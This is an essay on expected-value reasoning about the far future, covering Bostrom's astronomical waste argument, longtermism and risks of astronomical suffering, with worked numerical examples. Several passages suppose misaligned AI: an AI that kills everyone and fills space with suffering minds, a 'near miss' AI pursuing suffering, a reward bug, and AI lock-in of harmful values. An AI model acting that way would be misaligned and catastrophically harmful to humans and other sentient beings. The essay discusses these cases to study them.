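# Expected Value, Very Large Futures and Astronomically Bad Outcomes

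## Expected value and the size of the future

Ethicists who write about the far future often compare choices by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. When the future could contain trillions of lives or more, even a tiny probability can make the product enormous, and several philosophers have concluded that people today should care above all about how the far future goes. The best-known arguments of this kind concern enormously good futures. A smaller literature covers enormously bad futures, in which great numbers of beings suffer, and whether the same multiplication is the right way to think about them. Both draw on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, and on decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

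The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, use the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 and a 99% chance of winning nothing. The ticket's expected value is 0.01 × £300 + 0.99 × £0 = £3, so by this measure it is worth buying at £2 but not at £4. Losses count as negative values. If every losing ticket also carried a £5 penalty, the expected value would be £3 − £4.95 = −£1.95. Expected value theory is the claim that the best option is always the one with the highest expected value.

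Expected value calculations in ethics need a measure of how good an outcome is, instead of pounds. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it, with suffering counted as negative. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, describes the procedure as giving each life a number in proportion to how good it is for the person who lives it, then adding up the numbers. The number is positive for a good life, negative for a bad one, and zero for a life that is neither. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred people at level 5 both come to 1,000, so the total view ranks the two populations as equally good.

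On the total view, which population is better can depend on where the zero of the welfare scale is set. Twenty people at level 2 (total 40) are better than ten people at level 3 (total 30). But if the zero was in the wrong place and every life is really 1.5 units lower, the totals become 10 and 15, and the smaller population is better. A ranking by average welfare would not change. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that the total view is well defined only relative to a choice of zero, which philosophers usually place at the threshold where a life becomes worth living.

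A whole world has a zero point too. A world with nobody in it has a total value of zero, and so does a world in which the good and bad lives exactly cancel. If humanity died out and no other sentient beings remained, everything after that date would add nothing to the total. A future with more suffering than happiness would subtract from it. On the total view, extinction is therefore far from the worst possible outcome, and one future can be worse than extinction by as much as another is better.

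Some philosophers hold that a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive "critical level". Critical-level theories, which Greaves treats as variants of the total view, subtract this level from each person's welfare before adding up the total. If the critical level is 10, a future of ten thousand trillion people who all live at level 5 has a large negative value, even though all their lives are worth living. Whether a large future counts as good can therefore depend on the critical level, even if nobody's experience changes.

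A well-known objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however well off, there is a better one in which no life is more than barely worth living. Rival views also have counterintuitive implications. Ranking worlds by average welfare, for instance, can make it better to add a few miserable people than to add many moderately happy ones. Greaves surveys a series of proofs that no theory can satisfy every intuitively compelling condition at once. The total view is therefore one contested option among several, but the most influential argument about the far future relies on it.

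### The astronomical waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom begins by estimating how many people the nearby universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain needs about 10^17 or fewer. With one such computer per star, the supercluster could run about 10^38 simulated human minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 per second.

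A second estimate, for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person, assumes that each star supports 10 billion biological humans. The supercluster then holds 10^23 people, and each second of delay means more than 10^13 (ten trillion) fewer lives. Bostrom puts little weight on the exact numbers, because the argument depends only on their being huge.

If those lives would be worth living, and if value adds up across people and does not shrink with time, each second of delay wastes an immense amount of it. Bostrom argues that a utilitarian (someone who wants to maximize total welfare) should still put reducing existential risk ahead of faster technological progress, even though this waste might seem to make speed the top priority. He defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Galaxies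 last for billions of years, while human choices today could plausibly speed up or slow down space settlement by years or decades. People can have much more effect on whether settlement happens at all. Cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years (one percent of a billion years is 10 million years). Bostrom therefore offers utilitarians the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" as a simpler stand-in for maximizing expected welfare.

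According to Bostrom, the conclusion holds even with a modest discount on later lives and with goods such as diversity that grow more slowly than population, provided that a significant part of value still adds up across lives. It changes on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway. Someone with this view has to weigh safety against the chance that people alive today live long enough to benefit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines this trade-off for the development of AI far more capable than humans, and finds that on a person-affecting view even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

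### The premise that makes the future good

Bostrom explicitly assumes that the extra lives would be worthwhile, which the count of stars and computer operations cannot establish. He calls this assumption weak because people commonly suppose that even present human lives are typically worthwhile, and because a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably also secure the minimal conditions for a life worth living.

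The second reason concerns ability, but a civilization could have the means to give everyone a decent life and use them for something else. The premise that the average life would be good also matters more than its brief treatment suggests, because it alone determines whether delay counts as a loss or a gain. If the average life in the settled supercluster were as bad as Bostrom takes it to be good, each second of delay would spare 10^29 people a miserable existence, and the same arithmetic would favor delaying for as long as possible.

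In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restates the argument with more modest figures and explicit assumptions. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it does not matter when a life occurs. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, that makes 10^16 lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^−8) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. He proposes a rule of thumb, called maxipok, of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

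Maxipok loses information when used in place of expected value, because it sorts all futures into two bins, OK outcomes and existential catastrophes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction by bioweapons this century but make all of future civilization 5% less valuable. If the undamaged future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government (0.99 × 100) and 95 with it, but the government is still the better choice under maxipok. Maxipok also ignores differences between catastrophes. A policy that swapped extinction for a permanent hell would not change the probability of an OK outcome, even though on the total view extinction scores zero and a permanent hell far below zero. Bostrom points out that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, and that one could even be beneficial if it prevented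 something worse.

### Longtermism and its premises

Bostrom's argument is an ancestor of longtermism, the view that in many important decisions the best options are those that most improve the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note that humanity may have over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and perhaps a billion before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Greaves and colleagues use such spans to calculate an expected population. If humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the full billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is at least 10^14. They then take a published estimate that a $20 billion asteroid defense could cut the risk of extinction this century by one in two million, which gives an expected gain of 50 million lives at a cost of $400 each.

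That bargain again requires the lives to be good, and Greaves and colleagues concede that extinction would be the lesser evil if future lives will be bad overall. They maintain that pessimists should still be longtermists, since people can also influence what a surviving civilization is like, for example by shaping the values of advanced AI systems. This seems right. The claim that the far future matters most depends only on large stakes and some means of influence. It is often combined with the claim that preventing extinction is the best way to act on it, which also assumes that the future has positive expected value. Kruus disputes that assumption in *Axiological Cluelessness*.

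The stakes are also disputed. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines the objection that far-future effects are so hard to predict that near-term effects dominate the expected value of present actions. *High risk, low reward* argues that a high level of existential risk lowers the value of reducing it. Suppose that every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and that each century humanity survives is worth *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to *v*/*r*, a gain of exactly *v*, or one century's worth of value. That gain is large but not astronomical, because the risks of all later centuries remain. It becomes astronomical if the risk falls to a very low level after a few dangerous centuries. Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the total risk of never settling space, which is much harder to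 achieve than a one-point reduction in the risk in one century.

The moral side of the case comes apart into three premises, which Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, sets out:

- **Impartiality:** two lives that differ only in their date or place have the same moral value. Without this premise, lives in the far future could count for less simply because they are far away, and neither their happiness nor their misery would need to dominate present choices.
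- **Aggregation:** one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if it contains at least as great a total of the value of individual lives. Without it, a future a thousand times larger need not be a thousand times better or worse.
- **Expected value theory:** the best prospect is the one with the highest probability-weighted sum of value. Without it, the values of outcomes could stay as they are while a different rule ranked the gambles between them.

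In the published version of *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson renamed the second premise Additivity and noted that it leaves room for critical-level views about what each life contributes. Wilkinson also says that the three premises together are not the only route to longtermism. Other routes, however, do not make the numbers matter as directly.

A person can accept all three and still think that humanity's survival has negative expected value. Wilkinson includes the possibility that the future will be one of "immense misery", and in his simplest model a civilization's average value is as likely to be negative as positive.

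### Where very bad futures come in

Suppose that humanity's survival leads to a good future with probability *p* and to a terrible one with probability *q*, and that in all other cases the result is worth zero. Let *G* be the happiness in the good future and *B* the suffering in the terrible one, and let *w* be the weight that a unit of suffering gets relative to a unit of happiness. The expected value of survival is

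*pG* − *wqB*.

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 60%, *G* is 100, *q* is 1% and *B* is 1,000. With equal weights (*w* = 1), the result is 60 − 10 = 50, so survival is better than extinction. With *w* = 10, it is 60 − 100 = −40, so survival is worse. Disagreements about astronomical suffering risks, or s-risks (risks of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth), can take three forms.

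1. **Do very bad futures enter the sum?** Bostrom's calculation of 2003 in effect sets the second term to zero by assuming that the lives are worthwhile. Expected value theory gives no license to drop an outcome merely because it is unlikely or unpleasant to think about, so anyone who leaves the term out needs either evidence that *q* is negligible for its size or a reason to ignore small probabilities.

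2. **At what weight?** The total view has suffering and happiness on one scale, but it does not by itself fix how much happiness balances a given amount of agony. Someone could agree with Bostrom about every probability and every population figure and reach the opposite verdict on survival because of *w* alone.

3. **Should expected value be the rule at all?** A person may accept every number in the formula, *w* included, and still refuse the gamble, for example because the worst case should count for more than its probability implies. This can look like a large *w*, but the two come apart when there is no risk. Take a single world that is certain to contain 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone with *w* = 10 judges it worse than an empty world, while someone who objects only to gambling with terrible outcomes has no reason to.

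## What counts as a cosmically bad outcome

In the expression *pG* − *wqB*, *B* can stand for any amount of suffering, but researchers reserve the term s-risk for unprecedented amounts. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor require the suffering to be severe and to far exceed all the suffering that Earth has seen. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor compare it with future suffering instead in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works mainly on s-risks. They require an s-risk to be large relative to expected future suffering, and they count only suffering that people today could influence.

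These definitions can disagree in both directions. Suppose all the suffering in Earth's history totals 1 unit. If the expected suffering in the future is a billion units, an event that adds a thousand is an s-risk compared with history but negligible compared with expected future suffering. If the expected suffering is instead a hundredth of a unit, an event that adds another hundredth doubles it but is tiny compared with history. Read literally, Althaus and Gloor's wording would make that event an s-risk, which is surely not what they intend.

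Comparing an event with the suffering forecast for the future ensures that whatever qualifies is a sizable part of the problem for someone who wants to reduce suffering. However, an event can gain or lose the label when forecasts change. Comparing it with past suffering avoids this but requires an estimate of that suffering, which depends heavily on whether animals are included. Hundreds of millions of years of animal hunger, disease and predation set a much higher bar than human history alone. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists at present, and says that factory farming therefore does not qualify.

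### Extinction, wasted potential and futures that are bad on balance

S-risks overlap with several other kinds of bad future. Extinction may leave no suffering behind. Humanity may also survive and acquire advanced technology but achieve only a small part of the value it could have, which Bostrom calls "flawed realisation". One of his examples is a rich civilization of machines that have no conscious experience. Another is a small human population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem. Finally, a future of any size is bad on balance if its suffering exceeds its happiness.

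The table applies these distinctions to six cases. The last column uses the total view and gives suffering and happiness equal weight.

| Case | S-risk come true? | Existential catastrophe? | Bad on balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and leaves an empty universe | No | Yes | No (value zero) |
| Machines without experience replace humanity | No | Yes | No (value zero) |
| A small population lives in permanent misery on a wrecked Earth | No | Yes | Yes |
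| A galaxy holds 10^20 happy minds and a trillion tortured ones | Depends on the yardstick | Probably not | No |
| A universe holds 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones | Yes | Probably not | No |
| An AI system kills everyone and fills space with suffering minds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The galaxy, with its trillion tortured minds, is the hardest case. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* puts the number of land animals killed for meat at 10 billion or more per year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. If the rise was steady, that makes some two trillion animals in fifty years, so a trillion victims are not clearly beyond what has already happened on Earth unless their torment is far more intense or lasts far longer. If each of them suffers for a million years, the total is 10^18 years of torment. That is far more time than all humans together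 have lived, but wild animals may have lived through more over hundreds of millions of years, so whether the galaxy qualifies depends on how much wild animals' suffering counts. The galaxy could also fail Althaus and Gloor's test if the rest of the future held vastly more suffering.

The universe with 10^25 unhappy beings is Althaus and Gloor's example. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, a smaller share than in the galaxy, but they count it as an s-risk because the absolute number is so large. This is the main difference between an s-risk and a future that is bad on balance, since happiness elsewhere can change the balance without reducing the amount of suffering.

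Sotala and Gloor name three such outcomes. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", the suffering of a fraction of the population far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. If the same holds over everyone who will ever live, the outcome is a "pan-generational net suffering outcome". The difference between the last two matters because a bad millennium could come before a billion good years. Both count people without considering how happy or unhappy they are. A world in which 60% of people are mildly content and 40% are in agony is therefore not a net suffering outcome, although its value could be far below zero on the total view.

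### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

Bostrom introduced a grid for comparing risks in *Existential Risks* (2002). One axis is scope, the number of people at risk, and the other is intensity, how badly each of them would fare. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. In the 2013 version, Bostrom extended the scope axis to all future generations and renamed "terminal" to "crushing". He also added two labels in brackets, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for states much worse than death, but did not explore either.

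Sotala and Gloor fill in the hellish column with extended torture followed by death for a single person, and a "global hellscape" for the whole world. To show that the idea of fates worse than death is familiar, they cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to leave bed as worse than death. They acknowledge that these answers are predictions, not reports of experience. The survey supports including a hellish column, but it isn't evidence about whether a civilization could suffer such a fate.

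If s-risks belong in the far corner of the grid, with the widest scope and the greatest severity, they are all existential risks. Max Daniel took this position in a 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk, *S-risks*, and called them the worst existential risks. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, takes the same position, arguing that such suffering would drastically curtail humanity's potential. But Daniel added that, on some views, an s-risk could come true without an existential catastrophe. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters were full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard humanity's potential as fulfilled.

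The answer therefore depends on what "potential" means. For someone who thinks no future with severe suffering on this scale could be a success, every s-risk is existential. For a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering symmetrically, many are not. Existential catastrophes must also be permanent, so ten thousand years of horror followed by a flourishing civilization would not count as one. The grid obscures both points because it measures scope by how much of humanity a risk threatens. It has no obvious place for an enormous number of victims who make up a tiny share of the whole.

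### How suffering on this scale could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks by mechanism into incidental, agential (deliberate) and natural ones.

**Incidental s-risks** arise when the most efficient way to reach a goal causes suffering as a side effect, and nobody with power is willing to accept a less efficient way to avoid it. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. The most discussed future victims are digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Software is easy to copy, and Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. Baumann points out that animals evolved to learn from pain, so developers might likewise find that AI systems learn faster with negative reward signals, and sufficiently complex systems of that kind might suffer. Daniel adds that the first such systems might be "voiceless", unable to tell anyone about their suffering.

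A civilization might also create suffering in order to learn something. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes one that simulates the evolution of life in great detail to predict how alien societies behave. If the simulated animals are sentient, they suffer as real ones do, and sparing them would make the simulation less accurate. How worrying these possibilities are depends largely on how easily engineers can build useful minds that do not suffer. If it is easy, even slight concern for those minds may be enough to protect them, but it will not be enough if such minds are much harder to build or perform worse. Settlers could also cause suffering without any digital minds by seeding other planets with wildlife, which would reproduce the suffering of Earth's animals many times over.

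**Agential s-risks** require someone who wants to cause harm, whether from sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. Such motives are usually weak or restrained, so an account of these risks must include how people with such motives could gain control of astronomical resources. The guide's explanation is that Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually manipulative and eager for power. Advanced technology could then keep a cruel ruler in place indefinitely. Conflict could also lead to agential s-risks, since one side may threaten to cause suffering to make the other yield.

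An AI system could also acquire a cruel goal by accident. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with badly wrong goals would probably be indifferent to it. But if the designers had almost succeeded in making an AI care about preventing suffering, a small remaining error could make it try to cause suffering instead. The guide calls this a "near miss" and gives a harmless example. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as possible. This shows that such errors happen, but not that one would remain in a system powerful enough to matter, since its developers would have strong reasons to look for it.

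**Natural s-risks** arise without a powerful agent causing them. If many planets have wild animals, the total suffering could already be astronomical, and a future civilization might be able to relieve it but choose not to. Baumann considers these risks less worrying than the other kinds because nobody has observed life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering. If settlers spread wildlife, the resulting suffering would count as an incidental s-risk.

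Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. This is plausible as a claim about frequency, since indifference is much more common than cruelty. But someone who aims at suffering could make each victim's life far worse than a side effect would, so deliberate harm could contribute more to expected suffering than its probability suggests. Baumann says it is an open question how expected suffering is distributed across the different kinds, and warns that all the scenarios anyone has described may be a small fraction of the total.

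### Typical suffering and the worst few futures

A person who wants the future to contain less suffering can try to improve ordinary futures, for example by ending disease and cruelty to animals, or can try to prevent the worst ones. Which does more good depends on how unequal the possible futures are. As an invented example, take a hundred equally likely futures. Ninety of them contain 10 units of suffering each, nine contain 1,000, and one contains a million. Expected suffering is

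(90 × 10 + 9 × 1,000 + 1 × 1,000,000) / 100 = 10,099 units,

and the single worst future supplies 99% of it. Removing all suffering from the ninety ordinary futures would lower the expectation by 9 units. Halving the probability of the worst future would lower it by about 5,000.

In a heavy-tailed distribution like this one, rare, extreme cases dominate the average. The guide focuses on worst cases in the belief that future suffering has such a distribution, and offers two arguments. First, ordinary suffering may largely disappear without special effort, as medicine improves, moral concern widens and cultivated meat replaces farmed animals. Second, even if ordinary suffering persists, the universe today seems to contain very little suffering compared with what a civilization spread across the galaxies could create, so there is much more room for things to get worse than better.

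The second argument shows that the worst futures could be far worse than typical ones, but the conclusion holds only if they are also likely enough. If the worst future in the example had a probability of one in a billion, it would contribute a thousandth of a unit, and ordinary suffering would account for most of the sum. (People also dispute whether to act on such tiny probabilities at all.) The heavy tail is therefore an unmeasured hypothesis about how the future might go, and it could be wrong even if every scenario in the literature is possible.

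Focusing on the worst cases also makes sense only if they share causes that people alive today can influence. If the worst futures had hundreds of unrelated causes, preventing any one of them would change little. The guide's main candidate for a shared cause is the "lock-in" of harmful values by advanced AI, which could preserve its goals for a very long time.

### The case for giving s-risks priority

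Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures, where each extra ticket raises the chance of both utopia and horror. In their view, reducing the risk is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering exceeds one's exchange rate between the two. That rate is the *w* in the earlier formula, since *pG* − *wqB* is positive exactly when *pG*/*qB* is greater than *w*. With the earlier numbers, the ratio is 60/10 = 6, so survival has positive value for anyone whose *w* is below 6.

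Althaus and Gloor recommend preventing the worst futures rather than trying to make a very large future more likely. Lowering *q* or *B* raises the sum for any positive *w*, so this approach appeals to both optimists and pessimists. They accept that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering if both count equally, but they think many people overestimate the difference, partly because horrific possibilities are unpleasant to think about.

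Everyone would welcome fewer s-risks, but reducing them need not be anyone's top priority. Daniel argues that even if s-risks are the worst risks, preventing them is not necessarily the best thing to do, because that also depends on how probable they are, how easily people can reduce them and how many others are already trying. Althaus and Gloor argue that avoiding a broad class of terrible outcomes may take less precision than reaching utopia, which requires many things to go right at once. This is reasonable but untested, and the guide says it is unclear whether s-risks are easier to reduce than other long-term risks. Althaus and Gloor also argue that s-risks are neglected. In 2016 they could name only one organization that had made s-risks its main focus, and the encyclopedia entry by ignoranceprior and colleagues lists two. This argument is stronger than the one about precision, although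 work done for other reasons, such as reducing political polarization, may also help.

Some projects would reduce one kind of risk without affecting the other. Disaster shelters could help humanity survive without reducing suffering in the future that follows. Conversely, Daniel imagines a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after a thousand years. That would do little to prevent extinction, since the AI would have plenty of time to kill everyone, but it would end any suffering the AI was causing.

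### Estimates of probability

People who work on s-risks have mostly described the probability of s-risks by comparing it with that of extinction. Sotala and Gloor call the two probabilities comparable. Daniel said that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, because both depend on the same technologies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. These statements are compatible if moderately bad s-risks are much more probable than the worst ones. However, they are judgments from a small circle of researchers. Sotala, Gloor and Daniel all worked at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

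Althaus and Gloor argue that people underestimate the total probability of astronomical suffering because it could come about in so many ways. Twenty independent scenarios with a probability of 0.5% each would give a 9.5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.995^20). But the scenarios are not independent. Most of them require a civilization that spreads through space, and many require sentient software. If either proves impossible, so do many of the scenarios. The argument also requires a probability for each scenario, which can't be obtained by imagining more scenarios.

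Surveys of AI researchers mostly concern other outcomes. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The same paper reports a mean of 50.5% for a slightly different question put to the audience of a Harvard event, which suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is answering. Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

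None of these figures can be used as *q*. An empty universe, a comfortable life as an AI's pets and endless torture would all count as extinction or disempowerment, but their values on the total view are zero, positive and hugely negative respectively. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to the 2023 survey also gave a probability of at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes of AI. But the example in the question was human extinction, so the answers do not separate extinction from anything worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covered AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, which is too short a period and too small an area for s-risks.

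Surveys about digital minds come closer, since many s-risks require such minds. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median respondent gave a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience already existed, 25% that they would by 2034 and 70% by 2100. These estimates don't cover whether such systems would suffer.

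In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) report a survey of 67 specialists in digital minds, AI, forecasting, philosophy and related fields, conducted in early 2025. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. They asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to rate the net welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median rating was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20% expected net welfare to be negative.

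That 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability of catastrophe, and the question covers a single decade. The median participant expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind, which is a small population by the standards of the s-risk literature. Participants also had to give a net figure, so one who foresaw a mostly happy population with a tortured minority, like the galaxy in the table, could consistently have answered 6.

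## Whether the expected value of a long future is positive

The formula *pG* − *wqB*, in which *p* is the probability of a good future and *q* that of a terrible one, has a simple break-even point. Let the good future be worth 1 and the terrible one −*x*, so that *x* (which replaces *wB*) is the number of good futures it would take to make up for one terrible one. The expected value of survival is

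*p* × 1 + *q* × (−*x*) = *p* − *qx*,

which is negative whenever *x* is greater than *p*/*q*. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 2%, the break-even point is 0.3/0.02 = 15. With *x* = 10 the sum is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and with *x* = 20 it is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

The break-even point depends heavily on *q*, falling to 3 if *q* is 10% and rising to 150 if *q* is 0.2%. Nobody can estimate *q* that precisely, and some philosophers doubt that such vague probabilities can be used in an expected value calculation at all. The debate is therefore mostly about general reasons to expect good futures to be more probable, or more extreme, than bad ones.

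*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) makes the most detailed case for a positive expected value. It adopts the total view and concentrates on futures in which humanity's descendants settle space, since nearly all expected future beings live in those. Its arguments concern the present world, the motives of future agents, the option of deciding later and the effects on beings elsewhere. Critics have challenged most of them.

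### Extrapolating from today's world

The simplest forecast is that life on other planets will resemble life on Earth today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think human lives are probably good on average, because most people in surveys report being fairly content, and they expect human lives to improve. They think the lives of factory-farmed animals are probably bad on balance, but that people will probably abolish or reform factory farming. That leaves wild animals, whose average welfare is very uncertain and whose numbers are enormous. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human.

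Brauner and Grosse-Holz's mathematical model gives a positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. To see how much the weighting matters, suppose a human brain has 10^11 neurons and an insect's has 10^5. One human then counts as much as a million insects on the first rule and a thousand on the second. If a settled planet had 100,000 insects per human, the insects would together count a tenth as much as the humans on the first rule and a hundred times as much on the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that extrapolation leaves the sign of the sum unclear.

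Critics agree that the present is a poor guide to the future, but they think the hopeful parts of the forecast are too optimistic. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in a series on improving the long-term future, points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900. Someone predicting the twentieth century from the spread of moral concern would have missed it. Digital minds are less like humans than chickens are, so people may find it even harder to sympathize with them.

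Only humans could one day relieve the suffering of wild animals, which may give even a pessimist a reason to want humanity to survive. But humans could also spread that suffering to other planets. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that settlers spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth. In expectation, that adds one Earth's worth of wild animals. If their lives are as bad as those of Earth's animals and last as long, this chance alone cancels the benefit of ending all wild animal suffering on Earth.

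### What future agents will want

The most important part of the case is about motives. Future agents will have powerful technology and will use it to get what they want, so much depends on how their wishes compare with those that people today would have after long and careful reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the two sets of wishes may be parallel (the agents value the same things), orthogonal (they value things that reflective people are neutral about) or anti-parallel (they value exactly what reflective people think is bad).

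Wishes that are parallel or orthogonal to what is good both seem likely, but anti-parallel wishes seem unlikely, because wanting the exact opposite of what is good takes up only a small part of the vast space of possible goals. Sadism and hatred exist, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz think they are much weaker than benevolence and that society restrains them. If 5% of people want to torment some powerless group and 95% are opposed, the majority will probably pass laws against it, and fewer than 5% will actually do it.

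The expected value of a long future could be positive even if most futures are not good. In the good futures, some agents deliberately create happy minds, while in most of the bad ones, agents cause suffering only as a by-product of pursuing other goals. Agents usually produce much more of something per unit of resources when they aim at it than when it is a by-product. Good futures would therefore be further above zero in value than most bad futures are below it.

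Some invented numbers make the structure clearer. Let a future full of deliberately created happy lives be worth 1, with a probability of 30%. Give another 30% to futures in which indifferent agents cause suffering worth −0.02 as a by-product, and 1% to futures full of deliberately created misery, worth −1. The sum is

0.30 − 0.006 − 0.01 = 0.284.

The usual reply is that by-products can be terrible too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list war, slavery and factory farming as cases in which the harmful side effects outweighed the gains. They answer that even slight concern for digital workers could prevent most of the harm. Critics see no reason to count on this, given how often powerful people have accepted great harm to others for a small convenience. But in the example, by-product suffering would have to be almost fifty times worse to make the sum negative on its own.

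Two other changes can make the sum negative. The first is to count suffering for 19 times as much as happiness, in which case the two bad terms together outweigh the good one (19 × 0.016 = 0.304). The second keeps the weights equal but assumes that great value is much harder to create than great disvalue. Many longtermists think that a really good future needs a combination of things such as freedom, knowledge, friendship and contact with reality, and that a world of mindless bliss would lack most of what matters. A world of nothing but agony would be very bad without anything else. If the good futures in the example achieve only 5% of the value assumed, because the people in charge get some of these things wrong, they contribute 0.015, and the sum is −0.001.

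Forethought's essay gives some support to this worry. People who agree today that health and wealth are good may end up with incompatible ideas of the best future once they have the time and technology to pursue them, just as two people who set out from the same spot may be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The essay also considers how trade might help. If treating digital minds well is cheap, a minority who care about them could pay the indifferent majority to do so. This makes it more credible that a little concern can have a large effect, because the concern need not be widespread.

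But bargaining also allows threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat great numbers of them to extract resources from someone who does. If bad things weigh heavily against good ones, carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value, even if it took only a small share of resources. After considering these arguments, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, given survival, is 5–10% of the best feasible value, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. Both estimates are positive, but they are low enough that a modest error about the bad futures could make the expected value negative.

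Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect future agents to reflect on their values with more intelligence, more time and better knowledge of other beings' experiences than anyone has today. Critics reply that evolution and culture favor values that spread life, whatever its quality, and that this bias could survive a great deal of reflection. A civilization could then act on its considered values and still create astronomical suffering. This objection is strongest for someone who already gives suffering special weight and expects that most people will never agree, while someone with no settled view has more reason to trust better-informed successors.

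### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same to produce

If some agents create happiness on purpose and others create misery, it matters how much of each they can get from the same resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, uses the word "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same for pain. A civilization that spent a noticeable fraction of a galaxy's resources on either would make the experiences of all humans and animals negligible by comparison. The net pleasure in the galaxy would be roughly

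(energy spent on hedonium × *H*) − (energy spent on dolorium × *D*),

where *H* is the number of units of pleasure per joule and *D* the number of units of pain. If the good future and the terrible one spent equal amounts of energy in this way, *x* in the break-even formula would simply be *D*/*H*, before any extra moral weight on suffering.

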